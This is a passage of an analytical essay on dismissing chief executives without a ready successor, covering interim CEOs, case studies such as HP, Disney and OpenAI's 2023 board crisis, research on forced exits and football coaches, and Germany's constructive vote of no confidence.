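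If interims inflate reported earnings, studies that rely on those earnings will understate the damage during the interim period. They may also attribute the fall in earnings to the next chief executive when the accounting effect reverses. A board can reduce the incentive to inflate earnings by ruling the interim out of the permanent job, though some good candidates would then refuse to serve. If the board wants to use the interim period as a trial for the permanent job, Chen and colleagues advise it to set a clear and realistic target and to include directors who can tell real progress from accounting effects.

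### McDonald's in 2004 and Intel in 2024

Jim Cantalupo, the chief executive of McDonald's, died suddenly on 19 April 2004. Within hours the board promoted Charlie Bell, the president and chief operating officer, as his permanent successor. Bell learned soon afterwards that he had cancer and resigned in November. The directors immediately replaced him with Jim Skinner, the vice chairman. They had filled two vacancies in seven months without using an interim. Andrew McKenna, who became chairman when Cantalupo died, disliked interim appointments and, according to Esade, compared them to buying something on trial.

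McDonald's did not dismiss anyone in 2004, but the same kind of preparation made it easier to dismiss its chief executive in November 2019. The board fired Steve Easterbrook over a relationship with an employee and immediately promoted Chris Kempczinski, who ran the American business. Corporate Board Member treats the company as a model of emergency succession. Several executives had also gained experience running McDonald's large regional businesses.

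Intel had no permanent successor in place when Pat Gelsinger left on 1 December 2024, weeks after the company had reported a quarterly loss of $16.6 billion. Intel called his departure a retirement, but press reports said the directors had told him to retire or be removed. David Zinsner, the finance chief, and Michelle Johnston Holthaus, who ran the products business, became joint interim chief executives, while Frank Yeary, the chair, took on an executive role. Lip-Bu Tan, who had resigned from Intel's board in August 2024, took over on 18 March 2025, 107 days after Gelsinger left.

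The interims did make some decisions. In January 2025 Holthaus said that Intel would not sell Falcon Shores, a processor it had been developing for AI data centres. But when Tan arrived, Intel still had not settled the larger question of whether to separate its factories from its chip design business. The case shows that a board can dismiss a leader with only an interim arrangement ready, at least when keeping the leader looks very harmful to the company. We can't tell from it whether Intel would have dismissed its chief executive sooner if Tan or someone like him had been available earlier.

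### When an interim makes dismissal worthwhile

At the invented company, dismissing the chief executive with no successor ready left the owners with $962 million, compared with $1,000 million under the incumbent. An interim chief executive who cut the weekly loss from $3 million to $1 million during the 26-week gap would raise the $962 million to $1,014 million, and in that case the board should dismiss the incumbent. If the search lasted more than 40 weeks at that reduced weekly loss, the owners would be better off keeping the incumbent.

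If the interim's only effect were to cut the loss to $2 million a week, dismissal would leave $988 million and the board should keep the incumbent. But if the interim also gave the directors time to choose carefully, and this lowered the chance of failure from 30% to 20%, dismissal would leave $1,008 million and become worthwhile again. Rivolta's results on delay suggest that an unprepared board can get this second benefit.

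An interim makes dismissal practical if they can take ordinary decisions at once and the board can realistically expect to find someone better within months. Directors with useful contacts may shorten the search. In PanAgora's estimates, each additional 0.1 board seats held by the average director was associated with a search about two weeks shorter, although the model explained only around 5% of the variation. If no acceptable candidate is likely to take the job, perhaps because a founder or dominant shareholder would obstruct them, appointing an interim only postpones the choice the board could not make before the dismissal.

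Appointing an interim chief executive may also make a board less likely to dismiss the permanent successor. In *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?* (2026), Robert Langan found that permanent chief executives who followed an interim were considerably less likely to leave early because of poor performance than those who followed another permanent chief executive. According to Esade, directors who owned more shares were especially cautious, which suggests that they worried more about the company's value than about their own reputations. Boards might also excuse weak results because they know the new leader inherited a disrupted company.

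Langan found that share prices tended to fall when these successors did leave early, so the caution may be justified, though those companies may already have been in the worst trouble. *Interim CEO Successions*, which covered S&P 1500 companies from 2002 to 2016, found that companies performed worse under chief executives appointed after an interim than under those who took over directly. The gap was smaller where choosing a leader was hard. A board that relies on an interim to dismiss one leader may therefore be slower to dismiss the next if it chooses badly.

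## The record of hurried and failed replacements

A board that gets safely through the gap between leaders may still choose the next one badly. The directors may know too little about the person they appoint, or they may know the person well but misjudge what kind of leader the company needs. The company may also be in such trouble already that no successor could rescue it. A longer search helps most when the directors lack information. If they have misjudged what the company needs, it helps only if they use the time to reconsider, and it doesn't help if the business is already collapsing.

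### Hewlett-Packard, 2010 to 2011

Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer and printer maker, pushed out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, on 6 August 2010. A contractor's lawyer had accused him of sexual harassment. The company found no evidence of harassment, but the directors believed he had misled them about his relationship with the contractor. Hurd denied any impropriety. Fortune's *How Hewlett-Packard lost its way* (2012) describes what followed in detail, drawing on interviews with more than 70 people.

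Cathie Lesjak, HP's finance chief, became interim chief executive and ruled herself out of the permanent job. Four other executives wanted it. Todd Bradley, who ran the personal computer business, was the strongest candidate, but several senior colleagues said they would resign if he got the job. Hurd had at various times told three of the internal candidates that they would succeed him, but had told the board that none of them was ready.

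The search adviser to HP's board suggested Léo Apotheker, a former chief executive of the German software company SAP. SAP had forced him out in February 2010, about eight months after giving him sole charge. The directors knew this and knew that he had no background in hardware, which brought in about two-thirds of HP's revenue. They expected HP's executives and Ray Lane, the incoming chair, to coach him. According to Fortune, the adviser's report on Apotheker left out his unwillingness to be coached.

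Only the four directors on HP's search committee interviewed Léo Apotheker before the board hired him as chief executive. The committee urged the other directors to meet him, but none did, according to a New York Times report quoted in Gizmodo's *HP's Board Hired Its Failed CEO Without Even Meeting Him First*. One director asked whether the board was sure. Another later described him as "the best of a very unattractive group" of finalists. HP announced the appointment on 30 September, 55 days after his predecessor, Mark Hurd, left. Most analysts had expected an insider or an outsider with a stronger record, AP (2010) reported.

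HP's board replaced Hurd in 55 days, faster than the 90 that directors in the 2010 Rock Center survey expected to need. But HP was profitable and had a respected interim in charge, so the board could have taken longer. It could also have learned more in the same time if the directors who hadn't met the candidate had done so. Fortune reports that many of them were too tired from fighting one another over Hurd. Those quarrels, more than a deadline, explain why they knew so little about the candidate.

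Apotheker became HP's chief executive on 1 November 2010 and cut the company's financial forecasts in three successive quarters. On 18 August 2011, HP announced that it would buy the British software firm Autonomy, might spin off its personal computer business and would stop making its new tablet. The shares fell 20% the next day, a loss of $16 billion, according to Gupta and Henderson (2011), in *Insight*. The board dismissed him on 22 September, less than 11 months after he started. The share price had fallen by nearly half during his tenure, and AP (2011) put the loss of market value at $60 billion.

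HP paid $11.1 billion for Autonomy, according to Fortune (2015), and later wrote off $8 billion of it, as IT World Canada reports. HP blamed Autonomy for misrepresenting its value. An English judge largely agreed in 2022, but in 2025 he set damages at around £700 million, a small part of the write-off. Lesjak had warned the directors before the purchase that the price was too high. It was about 11 times Autonomy's revenue, while comparable companies sold for about three times theirs. The directors still approved the purchase unanimously, so they share responsibility for the loss, and it cannot all be attributed to the choice of Apotheker.

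The directors had hired Apotheker to expand the software business, and he did. Even if they had known him better, they might have chosen another software executive with similar plans. HP was also weaker when he arrived than it looked. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had fallen from $12 billion in 2008 to $8.4 billion in 2010, and staff surveys showed very low morale. Even a better successor would probably have disappointed investors in 2011, though perhaps without buying Autonomy.

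HP replaced Apotheker the same day with Meg Whitman, the former head of eBay. The board seems to have seriously considered nobody else, according to MediaPost's *Communications Snafus At The Heart Of H-P's CEO Woes*. She had no hardware experience either, but she had been an HP director for eight months, according to a company statement quoted by KUNC (2011). A management professor told Knowledge at Wharton that she would follow Apotheker's strategy and divest the personal computer business, but she soon announced that HP would keep it. Whitman ran HP until it split into two companies in 2015, and then led one of them until 2018. She was appointed faster than Apotheker and lasted much longer. Her long tenure shows that the directors were satisfied with her, but it is weaker evidence that the company did well.

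### Disney, Gap and Kohl's

Disney's directors had plenty of information about Bob Chapek, who had worked at the company since 1993 and ran its theme parks. He succeeded Bob Iger as chief executive in February 2020, just before the pandemic closed the parks. Iger stayed as executive chairman until the end of 2021 and directed the company's creative work. In June 2022 the board extended Chapek's contract by three years, but that November it removed him and brought Iger back.

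The directors had watched Chapek do the job for more than two years before the extension, so a longer search in 2020 would probably not have changed their minds. He may have been the wrong kind of leader for a company that depends on film-makers, but the pandemic and Iger's continued presence make this hard to judge. The board took much longer over the next choice. In October 2024 it said it would name Iger's successor in early 2026, more than three years after his return.

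The clothing retailer Gap removed Art Peck in November 2019 and had an interim chief executive for about four months before appointing Sonia Syngal, the head of its largest brand, Old Navy. She took over in March 2020, as the pandemic was closing shops. Gap fired her in July 2022, again with no permanent successor. By then the share price had fallen about 45% since Peck's exit, according to Murray, but that period includes the pandemic and a surge in costs as well as Syngal's decisions.

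The second search took about a year, and Gap chose Richard Dickson, an executive at the toymaker Mattel who had joined Gap's board eight months earlier. Sales at comparable stores and online then grew for seven quarters in a row up to autumn 2025. This fits Rivolta's finding that an unprepared board may gain from searching properly, although trading conditions were also easier when Dickson arrived than in 2020.

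Kohl's, an American department store chain, was not in a hurry when it chose Ashley Buchanan as chief executive. It announced his appointment in November 2024, while his predecessor was still in office. He started in January 2025, and the board dismissed him about three and a half months later. *From Kohl's CEO ousting to Kroger chief's sudden resignation* (Cabrey, 2025) explains that he had steered business towards a company founded by a woman with whom he had an undisclosed romantic relationship. The board made its chair, Michael Bender, interim chief executive and gave him the permanent job that November. The board had lacked information about Buchanan, but a few more weeks of interviews might not have uncovered something he was concealing. Sales were falling before he came, so we can learn little about him from the company's poor results.

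### Starbucks and Nestlé

Starbucks and the Swiss food company Nestlé each announced a dismissal and a permanent successor together. To recruit Brian Niccol, Starbucks had to give him about $85 million in cash and shares, mostly to replace awards he would lose by leaving Chipotle. Starbucks's share price rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement, but comparable sales fell year on year until the summer of 2025. They then grew by 1% in the quarter that ended that September, a year after Niccol started. Profit margins fell in the meantime as he spent more on staff and closed some shops.

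Nestlé dismissed Laurent Freixe in September 2025, after a year as chief executive, because he had not disclosed a relationship with an employee who reported to him. Philipp Navratil, the head of its Nespresso coffee business, took over immediately. Freixe had also replaced his predecessor at short notice. He had worked at Nestlé for nearly four decades, but the company's long experience of him did not prevent this kind of failure.

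Disruption continued after the quick handover. Nestlé's chair left ahead of schedule that same month, and in October Navratil announced 16,000 job cuts over two years. In January 2026 the company recalled infant formula in many countries because an ingredient from a supplier might have contained a toxin. A few months of results can't show whether Navratil was a good choice as chief executive, and a recall over a supplier's ingredient is poor evidence about how the board chose him.

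### Average outcomes after forced exits

FM magazine's *The cost of a forced CEO succession* (2015) reports the most quoted averages, which come from Strategy&, the consulting firm formerly called Booz. Chief executives who took over after a forced exit had a median tenure of 4.2 years, compared with 5.6 years for those who took over after a planned succession. Over a decade, boards forced out 36% of chief executives hired from outside and 25% of those promoted from within.

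These figures do not control for the state of the company. Boards are more likely to dismiss leaders of troubled companies, and the next leader inherits their problems. Troubled companies also hire more outsiders. According to Murray, Larcker found that when boards force out underperforming chief executives, outsiders replace about half of them. Some of the difference between 36% and 25% may therefore come from outsiders taking harder jobs. A board that has dismissed one leader may also be quicker to dismiss another, which would shorten tenures even if the leaders it chose were no worse.

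Strategy& also estimated that companies with a forced exit lost about $1.8 billion more in value each year than they would have with a planned one, but the returns behind this estimate point to a different conclusion.

| Type of succession | Median shareholder return, year before | Median shareholder return, year after |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | −0.5% | −3.5% |
| Forced | −13.0% | −0.6% |

Companies with forced exits did far worse in the year before the change and slightly better in the year after it. Because most of the loss came before the dismissals, they can hardly have caused it. More likely, the loss led to the dismissals, and the $1.8 billion mainly measures how badly those companies were already doing.

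### The missing comparison

Judging a replacement properly requires knowing how the company would have done under the old leader. Nobody can observe this, and comparing results before and after the change is a poor substitute. Suppose a company normally earns 8% on its assets, but bad luck reduces this to 5% and the board dismisses the chief executive. If luck then returns to normal, an equally able successor will appear to have added three percentage points. A worse one, under whom the company normally earns 7%, will appear to have added two. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a declining industry, a better leader can appear worse than the last one because results may fall anyway.

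Huson, Malatesta and Parrino (2004), in *Managerial succession and firm performance*, compared companies that changed their chief executive with others in similar difficulty. Their 2002 draft describes 1,344 successions at large American companies from 1971 to 1994, of which 16% were forced. They matched each company with others, usually in the same industry, whose operating profit as a share of assets was within 10% of its own in the year before the change. They then measured how much more the company improved than this group over the next few years.

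In the draft, operating profit rose more after dismissals than in the comparison group, by an average of 1.3% of assets from the year before the change to the third year after it. This average suggests that the typical successor was better than the leader they replaced, but the median gain was not distinguishable from zero, so a minority of strong recoveries may account for much of the average. Gains after voluntary departures were not reliably different from those after dismissals. Matching on past profits also can't account for what directors knew privately, such as whether a large customer was about to leave.

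Across all successions, the draft found greater improvement when companies appointed outsiders, but it found no significant difference among successions that followed a dismissal. Outsiders may be more likely both to improve a company and to lose the job if boards hire them to make riskier changes.

Other research is less favourable to dismissals. *Dust in the Wind* (van Ours, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Hilger and colleagues, which covered 91 studies of executive dismissals published between 1960 and 2010. The average effect on performance was not statistically different from zero. Boards may gain something on average from replacing a leader, but the evidence does not support expecting a large improvement.

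### Football coaches

Football offers better comparisons because clubs play often, results are public and bookmakers' odds show what informed people expected. *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams* (van Ours and van Tuijl, 2016) covers 14 seasons of the top Dutch league. Teams that replaced their coach during a season did better afterwards, but so did teams that kept their coach after a similar slump. Van Ours and van Tuijl concluded that the replacements had not helped.

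Van Ours repeated the comparison with seven later seasons and 31 replacements. He paired each replacement with a season in which the same club had fallen equally far short of expectations but kept its coach. Teams gained 0.21 points a match after a replacement and 0.38 where the coach stayed. Adjusting for the strength of opponents narrowed the gap, with gains of 0.27 and 0.34, and neither difference was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published error estimates, the data do not rule out a true benefit from replacement of up to about 0.2 points a match, or roughly one extra win (three points) over half a season.

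These replacements are hurried almost by definition. A club must usually choose from coaches who are out of work, and the new coach inherits the same players. If haste were generally ruinous, teams that changed coach should have done clearly worse than teams that didn't. The studies don't show this, but they also don't compare quick searches with slow ones.

A club may still be right to risk changing its coach. In a simple model by van Ours, a coach's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the club gains nothing from a coach whose ability is below 0.6, perhaps because it would be relegated. An incumbent known to have an ability of 0.55 is better than the average newcomer, at 0.5, but is certain to fail. A newcomer has a 40% chance of success, so the club should change coach. A board whose company is close to bankruptcy could reason the same way, and many of its replacements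 would fail even though each dismissal was sensible.

The comparison with companies has limits. About a quarter of the Dutch coaches lost their jobs during a season, whereas boards dismiss around 3% of chief executives a year. Dismissed coaches often find another club quickly. Dutch coaches also do not buy the players, while a chief executive can commit a company to a purchase like Autonomy, whose effects last for years. Van Ours thinks his findings are most relevant to firms that attract a lot of media attention and have clear, frequent measures of output.

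### Whether haste itself does harm

In the company cases, the time a board took to find a permanent successor does not separate good appointments from bad ones.

| Successor | Wait for a permanent appointment | What directors could know beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apotheker, HP | 55 days | Most had never met him | Dismissed within 11 months |
| Whitman, HP | None | Fellow director for eight months | Led HP until it split in 2015 |
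| Chapek, Disney | None | Long-serving executive | Removed after 33 months |
| Syngal, Gap | About 4 months | Head of Gap's largest brand | Removed after more than two years |
| Dickson, Gap | About a year | Fellow director for eight months | Sales recovered |
| Buchanan, Kohl's | None, chosen in advance | Outsider with a public record | Dismissed within four months |
| Niccol, Starbucks | None | Outsider with a public record | Sales began to recover after a year |
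| Freixe, Nestlé | None | Long-serving executive | Dismissed after a year |

Eight well-known cases can't establish a general rule, particularly as failures attract more attention than successes. They do show that a board can appoint someone at once and still make an informed choice, and that knowing a candidate for years does not prevent misconduct or a poor fit. A short vacancy may follow years of preparation, so its length is a bad measure of haste.

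Cvijanović and colleagues' findings on succession plans and Rivolta's on delay also suggest that information matters more than speed, although differences in how well companies are run may partly explain both results.

At the invented company, each week of vacancy costs $3 million and a failed appointment costs $200 million, so an extra week of searching is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1.5 percentage points. If an interim leader cuts the weekly loss to $1 million, the threshold falls to half a point. Early checks, such as speaking to people who have worked for the candidate, could easily reduce the risk by that much, but a twentieth week of interviews probably would not. Haste is therefore most harmful when it leads a board to skip cheap, informative checks, many of which directors can do before there is a vacancy.

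## OpenAI in November 2023

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, they had enough votes, a signed document and an interim chief executive to announce. She had never committed to supporting the dismissal, and within two days she was working to reverse it. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The week is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. Witnesses gave sworn depositions in 2025, and in spring 2026 a jury heard parts of them and saw texts and documents from the week. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict concerned Musk's claims, so it doesn't settle whose account of the dismissal is right. The witnesses were recalling events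 from about two years earlier, so where their testimony differs from the texts, the texts are usually better evidence.

### What the directors had prepared

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

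*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's October 2025 testimony. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". By his account, the board's membership was the obstacle during that year, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. He did not mention the lack of a successor.

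The new majority might not have lasted, because the board was trying to add members and could not agree on whom. In a deposition quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert. He generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. Hermalin and Weisbach modelled this kind of bargaining over board seats. At OpenAI, the bargaining gave Altman's critics a reason to act while they still had the votes.

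At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He did not speak to several of the people the memo named as witnesses, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He told the lawyers that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

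On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). She was a strong choice on paper. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* reports that she oversaw engineering, research, products and safety and was OpenAI's main contact with Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, having committed more than $13 billion since 2019, and supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models.

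It is less clear what Murati had agreed to. Brockman wrote on the day of the dismissal that Murati had learned of it the night before. Murati testified that the directors asked her to take over, and Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. In the testimony that reporters have described, neither woman mentioned a promise by Murati to defend the dismissal to the staff.

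The directors did not consult the staff, and Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". According to press reports from 2023, Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Secrecy was useful because Altman could have organised resistance if he had heard of the plan, but it also meant that the directors never found out whether the people OpenAI depended on would accept a new leader. The directors had spent weeks gathering evidence against Altman but, as far as the testimony shows, about one evening on his replacement.

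### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors told Altman in a video call at noon on Friday 17 November that they were dismissing him. They then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, that Murati would take over at once and that they would search for a permanent successor. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned that day. Three senior researchers also quit in protest, according to Davis's *Where we are with the Sam Altman saga*.

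According to Fortune (2023), Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters for talks by Sunday, and Murati herself was among the executives pressing the board to reinstate him. Sutskever testified that in one meeting the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, but he disagreed with her.

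That night Murati and Altman exchanged dozens of texts. She told him that things looked "very bad" and that the directors were sure of their decision and wanted another chief executive in place within hours. She hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help reverse the decision. When the board issued a statement defending the dismissal, she apparently told Nadella that she would not put her name to it.

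The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

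Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four signatories to keep a seat. Microsoft had a say in the negotiations. GeekWire reports that its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, responded to the suggestion of one director with a "strong, strong no" in a text thread with Altman and Nadella.

### Looking for a leader after the vacancy

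All the known approaches to outside candidates came after the dismissal. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, in which Anthropic would also have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Drew explains in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could then have run both companies. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were both on the call with the board, had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020.

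According to Sutskever, Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and the talks ended very quickly. He said he was "very unhappy" about it, but that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed his account after its release.

Press reports that week said the directors had also approached Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, and that both had declined. Those reports relied on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than the depositions. If they are right, Shear was at least the fourth person considered in about two days. Shear publicly promised to hire an investigator to examine how the dismissal came about, so he had not committed to defending it either.

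### Where the accounts conflict

Bensinger and Babu, who covered Murati's testimony for Reuters, report that she wanted Altman to continue and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), a live blog from the courtroom, reports that she also criticized how the directors reached their decision. The table compares her testimony and Sutskever's with other accounts.

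| Question | Version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Did Murati want Altman removed? | Toner: concerns from Murati and Sutskever materially advanced the board's own | Field |
| | Murati: she had complaints about his management but wanted him to stay | Bensinger and Babu |
| Did the directors explain their reasons to her? | Murati's testimony: they were not transparent, and nobody could trust their process | Robertson and colleagues |
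| | Murati's text to Altman that Sunday night: they had walked her through all the reasons | Field |
| Who proposed the merger? | Sutskever: he does not know whether Toner or Anthropic made the first contact | *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* |
| | Toner: disputes his account of the talks | Marketing AI Institute |

The first two versions can both be true, because an executive may complain about a boss for years without wanting him fired. The directors seem to have taken Murati's complaints as a sign that she would support the dismissal. Her testimony about transparency is harder to reconcile with her text. She may have received a full explanation only after two days of asking, or she may have been thinking of what the board told everyone else. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, Sutskever said Toner suggested the merger, but the transcript does not support that.

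### Named and committed successors

Murati was a named successor, meaning that the board had chosen her and given her the post. A committed successor has also agreed beforehand, knowing the reasons for the dismissal, to defend it to staff and partners and to stay in the job when they object. Murati was willing to run the company for a few days while she tried to bring Altman back. The definition of a ready successor already included willingness, but OpenAI's case shows that willingness to hold the title is not enough.

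An interim chief executive who opposes the dismissal can harm the board's position more than a vacancy would, because she has the authority and contacts of the office. Murati could speak for OpenAI to Microsoft and to its staff. Her texts suggest that she had used her new powers to rehire Altman, and that D'Angelo knew. The directors then had to remove a second leader within three days, and the staff who signed the letter objected to her removal as well as to Altman's.

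Toner criticised Murati for not telling her team that she had contributed to the board's decision. She testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati disputes that she was passive. In June 2026 she said that she had known throughout what she needed to do, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Both women have reputations to protect, but the texts support Murati's claim that she was active, though mostly on Altman's behalf.

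### How a committed successor might have held the company

If Murati had agreed to all of this before Friday, then as chief executive she could have said on the first afternoon that she was staying, and persuaded a few research leaders to say the same. That could have changed what employees expected each other to do before the letter existed. The staff's threat to leave depended heavily on those expectations. An employee who left alone would give up valuable shares, but those shares might be worth very little if 700 colleagues left.

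She could also have given the staff an explanation. In September 2022 she had written down her complaints about Altman, apparently for him to read, and blamed "constant panic" for chaos and turnover in the company's projects. Colleagues who had been through the same changes of plan might have trusted her account more than a short statement from directors they hardly knew.

Murati also had some time, because Nadella didn't announce his offer until late on Sunday, after the talks about Altman's return had failed. Until then Microsoft needed OpenAI to keep working, and Murati was the person its executives already dealt with. On this argument, Sutskever's change of mind also looks avoidable. He testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and he might not have thought so if the interim chief executive had been holding the staff together.

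### Why any successor might have failed

Brockman and the three researchers left before anyone could judge how Murati would lead. She would also have needed reasons for the dismissal that she was free to give. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision, including Altman's failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT and his claim that a safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. The directors made none of this public that week, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes them as reluctant to explain their decision. A loyal interim CEO who also had to keep the reasons private could only have asked people to trust her.

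Speaking openly would also have been risky for Murati. If she had told the staff that much of the evidence came from her, some would have concluded that she had brought down her boss to get his job. A successor who had no part in the complaints would have avoided this problem, but the directors had no other internal candidate ready.

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. According to Heath, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure averages more than $30 million each for about 770 people, although holdings must have been very uneven and former employees may have owned some of the shares. The company was also preparing a sale that would have let employees cash out some shares, and many feared the dismissal would end it. Bringing Altman back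 was the obvious way to protect both the sale and the value of their shares.

Sutskever denied that he was worried about his own shares, which were worth about $4 billion. Staff who left for Microsoft would have given up their OpenAI shares unless Microsoft paid for them. Lightcap's text shows that somebody had estimated the cost at $25 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI over four years, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had agreed to pay. Without such an agreement, a committed successor could have told the staff that their shares were safest if they stayed.

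Microsoft was the hardest obstacle to replacing Altman. It supplied OpenAI's computers, and according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, it had rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people), so Altman's team could have continued much of its work at Microsoft. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". A successor Nadella opposed might have kept the staff for a while but still lost OpenAI's main source of money and computing power.

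The directors chose not to explain the dismissal and could have changed that, but they could not control Microsoft. A committed successor would therefore probably have failed if the board had stayed silent. If the board had published its reasons and assured Microsoft early that its products would be safe, the successor would have had a reasonable chance, though hardly better than even. The directors could not have sought Microsoft's support before Friday without a serious risk that Altman would hear of it. But they could have agreed terms with Murati privately, since she already knew of the complaints against him.

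### An unusual company

Several differences between OpenAI and an ordinary listed company made the dismissal harder to sustain. OpenAI's directors had a duty to a charitable mission and had no shareholders to support them. Its employees could find work at rival laboratories within days, and one partner could offer to hire them all. Hewlett-Packard's dismissal of Mark Hurd in 2010 was not reversed, although the interim chief executive did not want the permanent job. An interim leader's lack of commitment may matter much less when the dismissed leader cannot take the staff elsewhere.

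We also can't infer from one case how often an uncommitted interim undoes a dismissal, or how Murati would have behaved if the directors had approached her earlier and fully explained their decision. She might have refused the post, in which case they would have learned on Thursday what they discovered over the weekend. The case is weak evidence about why boards keep poor leaders, because this board did dismiss its chief executive without a ready successor.

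## Rules that settle the successor before the removal

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman before finding a lasting replacement. By contrast, Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, can remove a chancellor only by electing the next one. Under American law, a deputy automatically takes over when the holder of most senior government posts is removed, so nobody has to agree on a successor first. Both rules prevent a gap in leadership, but the German rule makes removing a leader harder, while the American one makes it easier.

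### Germany's constructive vote of no confidence

Article 67 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the Bundestag to declare that it has no confidence in the chancellor "only by electing a successor" (official translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice). A quarter of the members must propose a named candidate. At least 48 hours later, the Bundestag votes by secret ballot. The candidate needs votes from more than half of all members, so every abstention helps the incumbent. The federal president must then dismiss the old chancellor and appoint the new one.

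Political scientists call this a constructive vote of no confidence. ConstitutionNet's *Constructive Vote of No Confidence* explains that it offers more stability than an ordinary no-confidence vote while still letting the legislature remove the head of government. The drafters of the Basic Law were thinking of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, in which the far left and the far right could vote together against a government even though they would never have formed one together. But such votes ended only a few of Weimar's cabinets. Most fell because a coalition broke up or the president withdrew his support, which Article 67 would not have prevented.

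The opposition first used the procedure in April 1972, after defections had worn away the majority of Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic chancellor. Its candidate, Rainer Barzel, got 247 votes and needed 249. Later evidence indicates that the East German secret police had paid at least one opposition member to withhold his vote. Brandt stayed in office but could not govern normally, and the next day the Bundestag rejected part of his budget in a tied vote. He then used Article 68 of the constitution, which lets a chancellor call a confidence vote and, after losing it, ask the president to dissolve parliament. Brandt lost such a vote on purpose in September and won the election in November.

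The only successful attempt came on 1 October 1982. The Free Democrats had left Helmut Schmidt's coalition and agreed to support Helmut Kohl, the Christian Democratic leader. Kohl won with 256 votes and took office the same day, so Germany had no interim government. Many people objected that voters had backed the Free Democrats in 1980 as Schmidt's partners. Kohl was legally chancellor, but he evidently thought he needed voters' backing too, so he arranged to lose a confidence vote in order to hold an early election, which he won in March 1983.

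Spain has a similar rule. In May 2018 a court convicted people close to the governing People's Party in a large corruption case, and the Socialists proposed their leader, Pedro Sánchez, to replace Mariano Rajoy as prime minister. Parliament elected him on 1 June by 180 votes to 169, eight days after the verdict. Sánchez's party held only 84 of the 350 seats, and the rest of his votes came from parties that agreed on little except removing Rajoy. In February 2019 some of them helped defeat his budget, and he had to call an election. A constructive vote therefore guarantees that a majority accepts the new leader on the day, but that majority may not support the leader's later decisions.

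### Whether the rule keeps governments in office longer

Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson, in *Government Termination and Government Stability*, compare the constructive vote with the ordinary kind and argue that having to agree on an alternative government makes it harder to overthrow the current one. *Constitutional Power and Competing Risks*, which covers governments in eastern and western Europe, found that constitutional limits on how a government can end strongly affect how long it survives and how it falls. But that finding covers many rules together, including presidents' powers over cabinets, so it does not isolate the effect of the constructive vote.

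The effect of the constructive vote of no confidence is hard to isolate because only a few countries have the rule, and they chose it, often because they feared instability. Versions of the rule also differ, and Brunclík's *Konstruktivní vyslovení nedůvěry jako nástroj k posílení pozice vlády vůči parlamentu* uses five variables to distinguish them.

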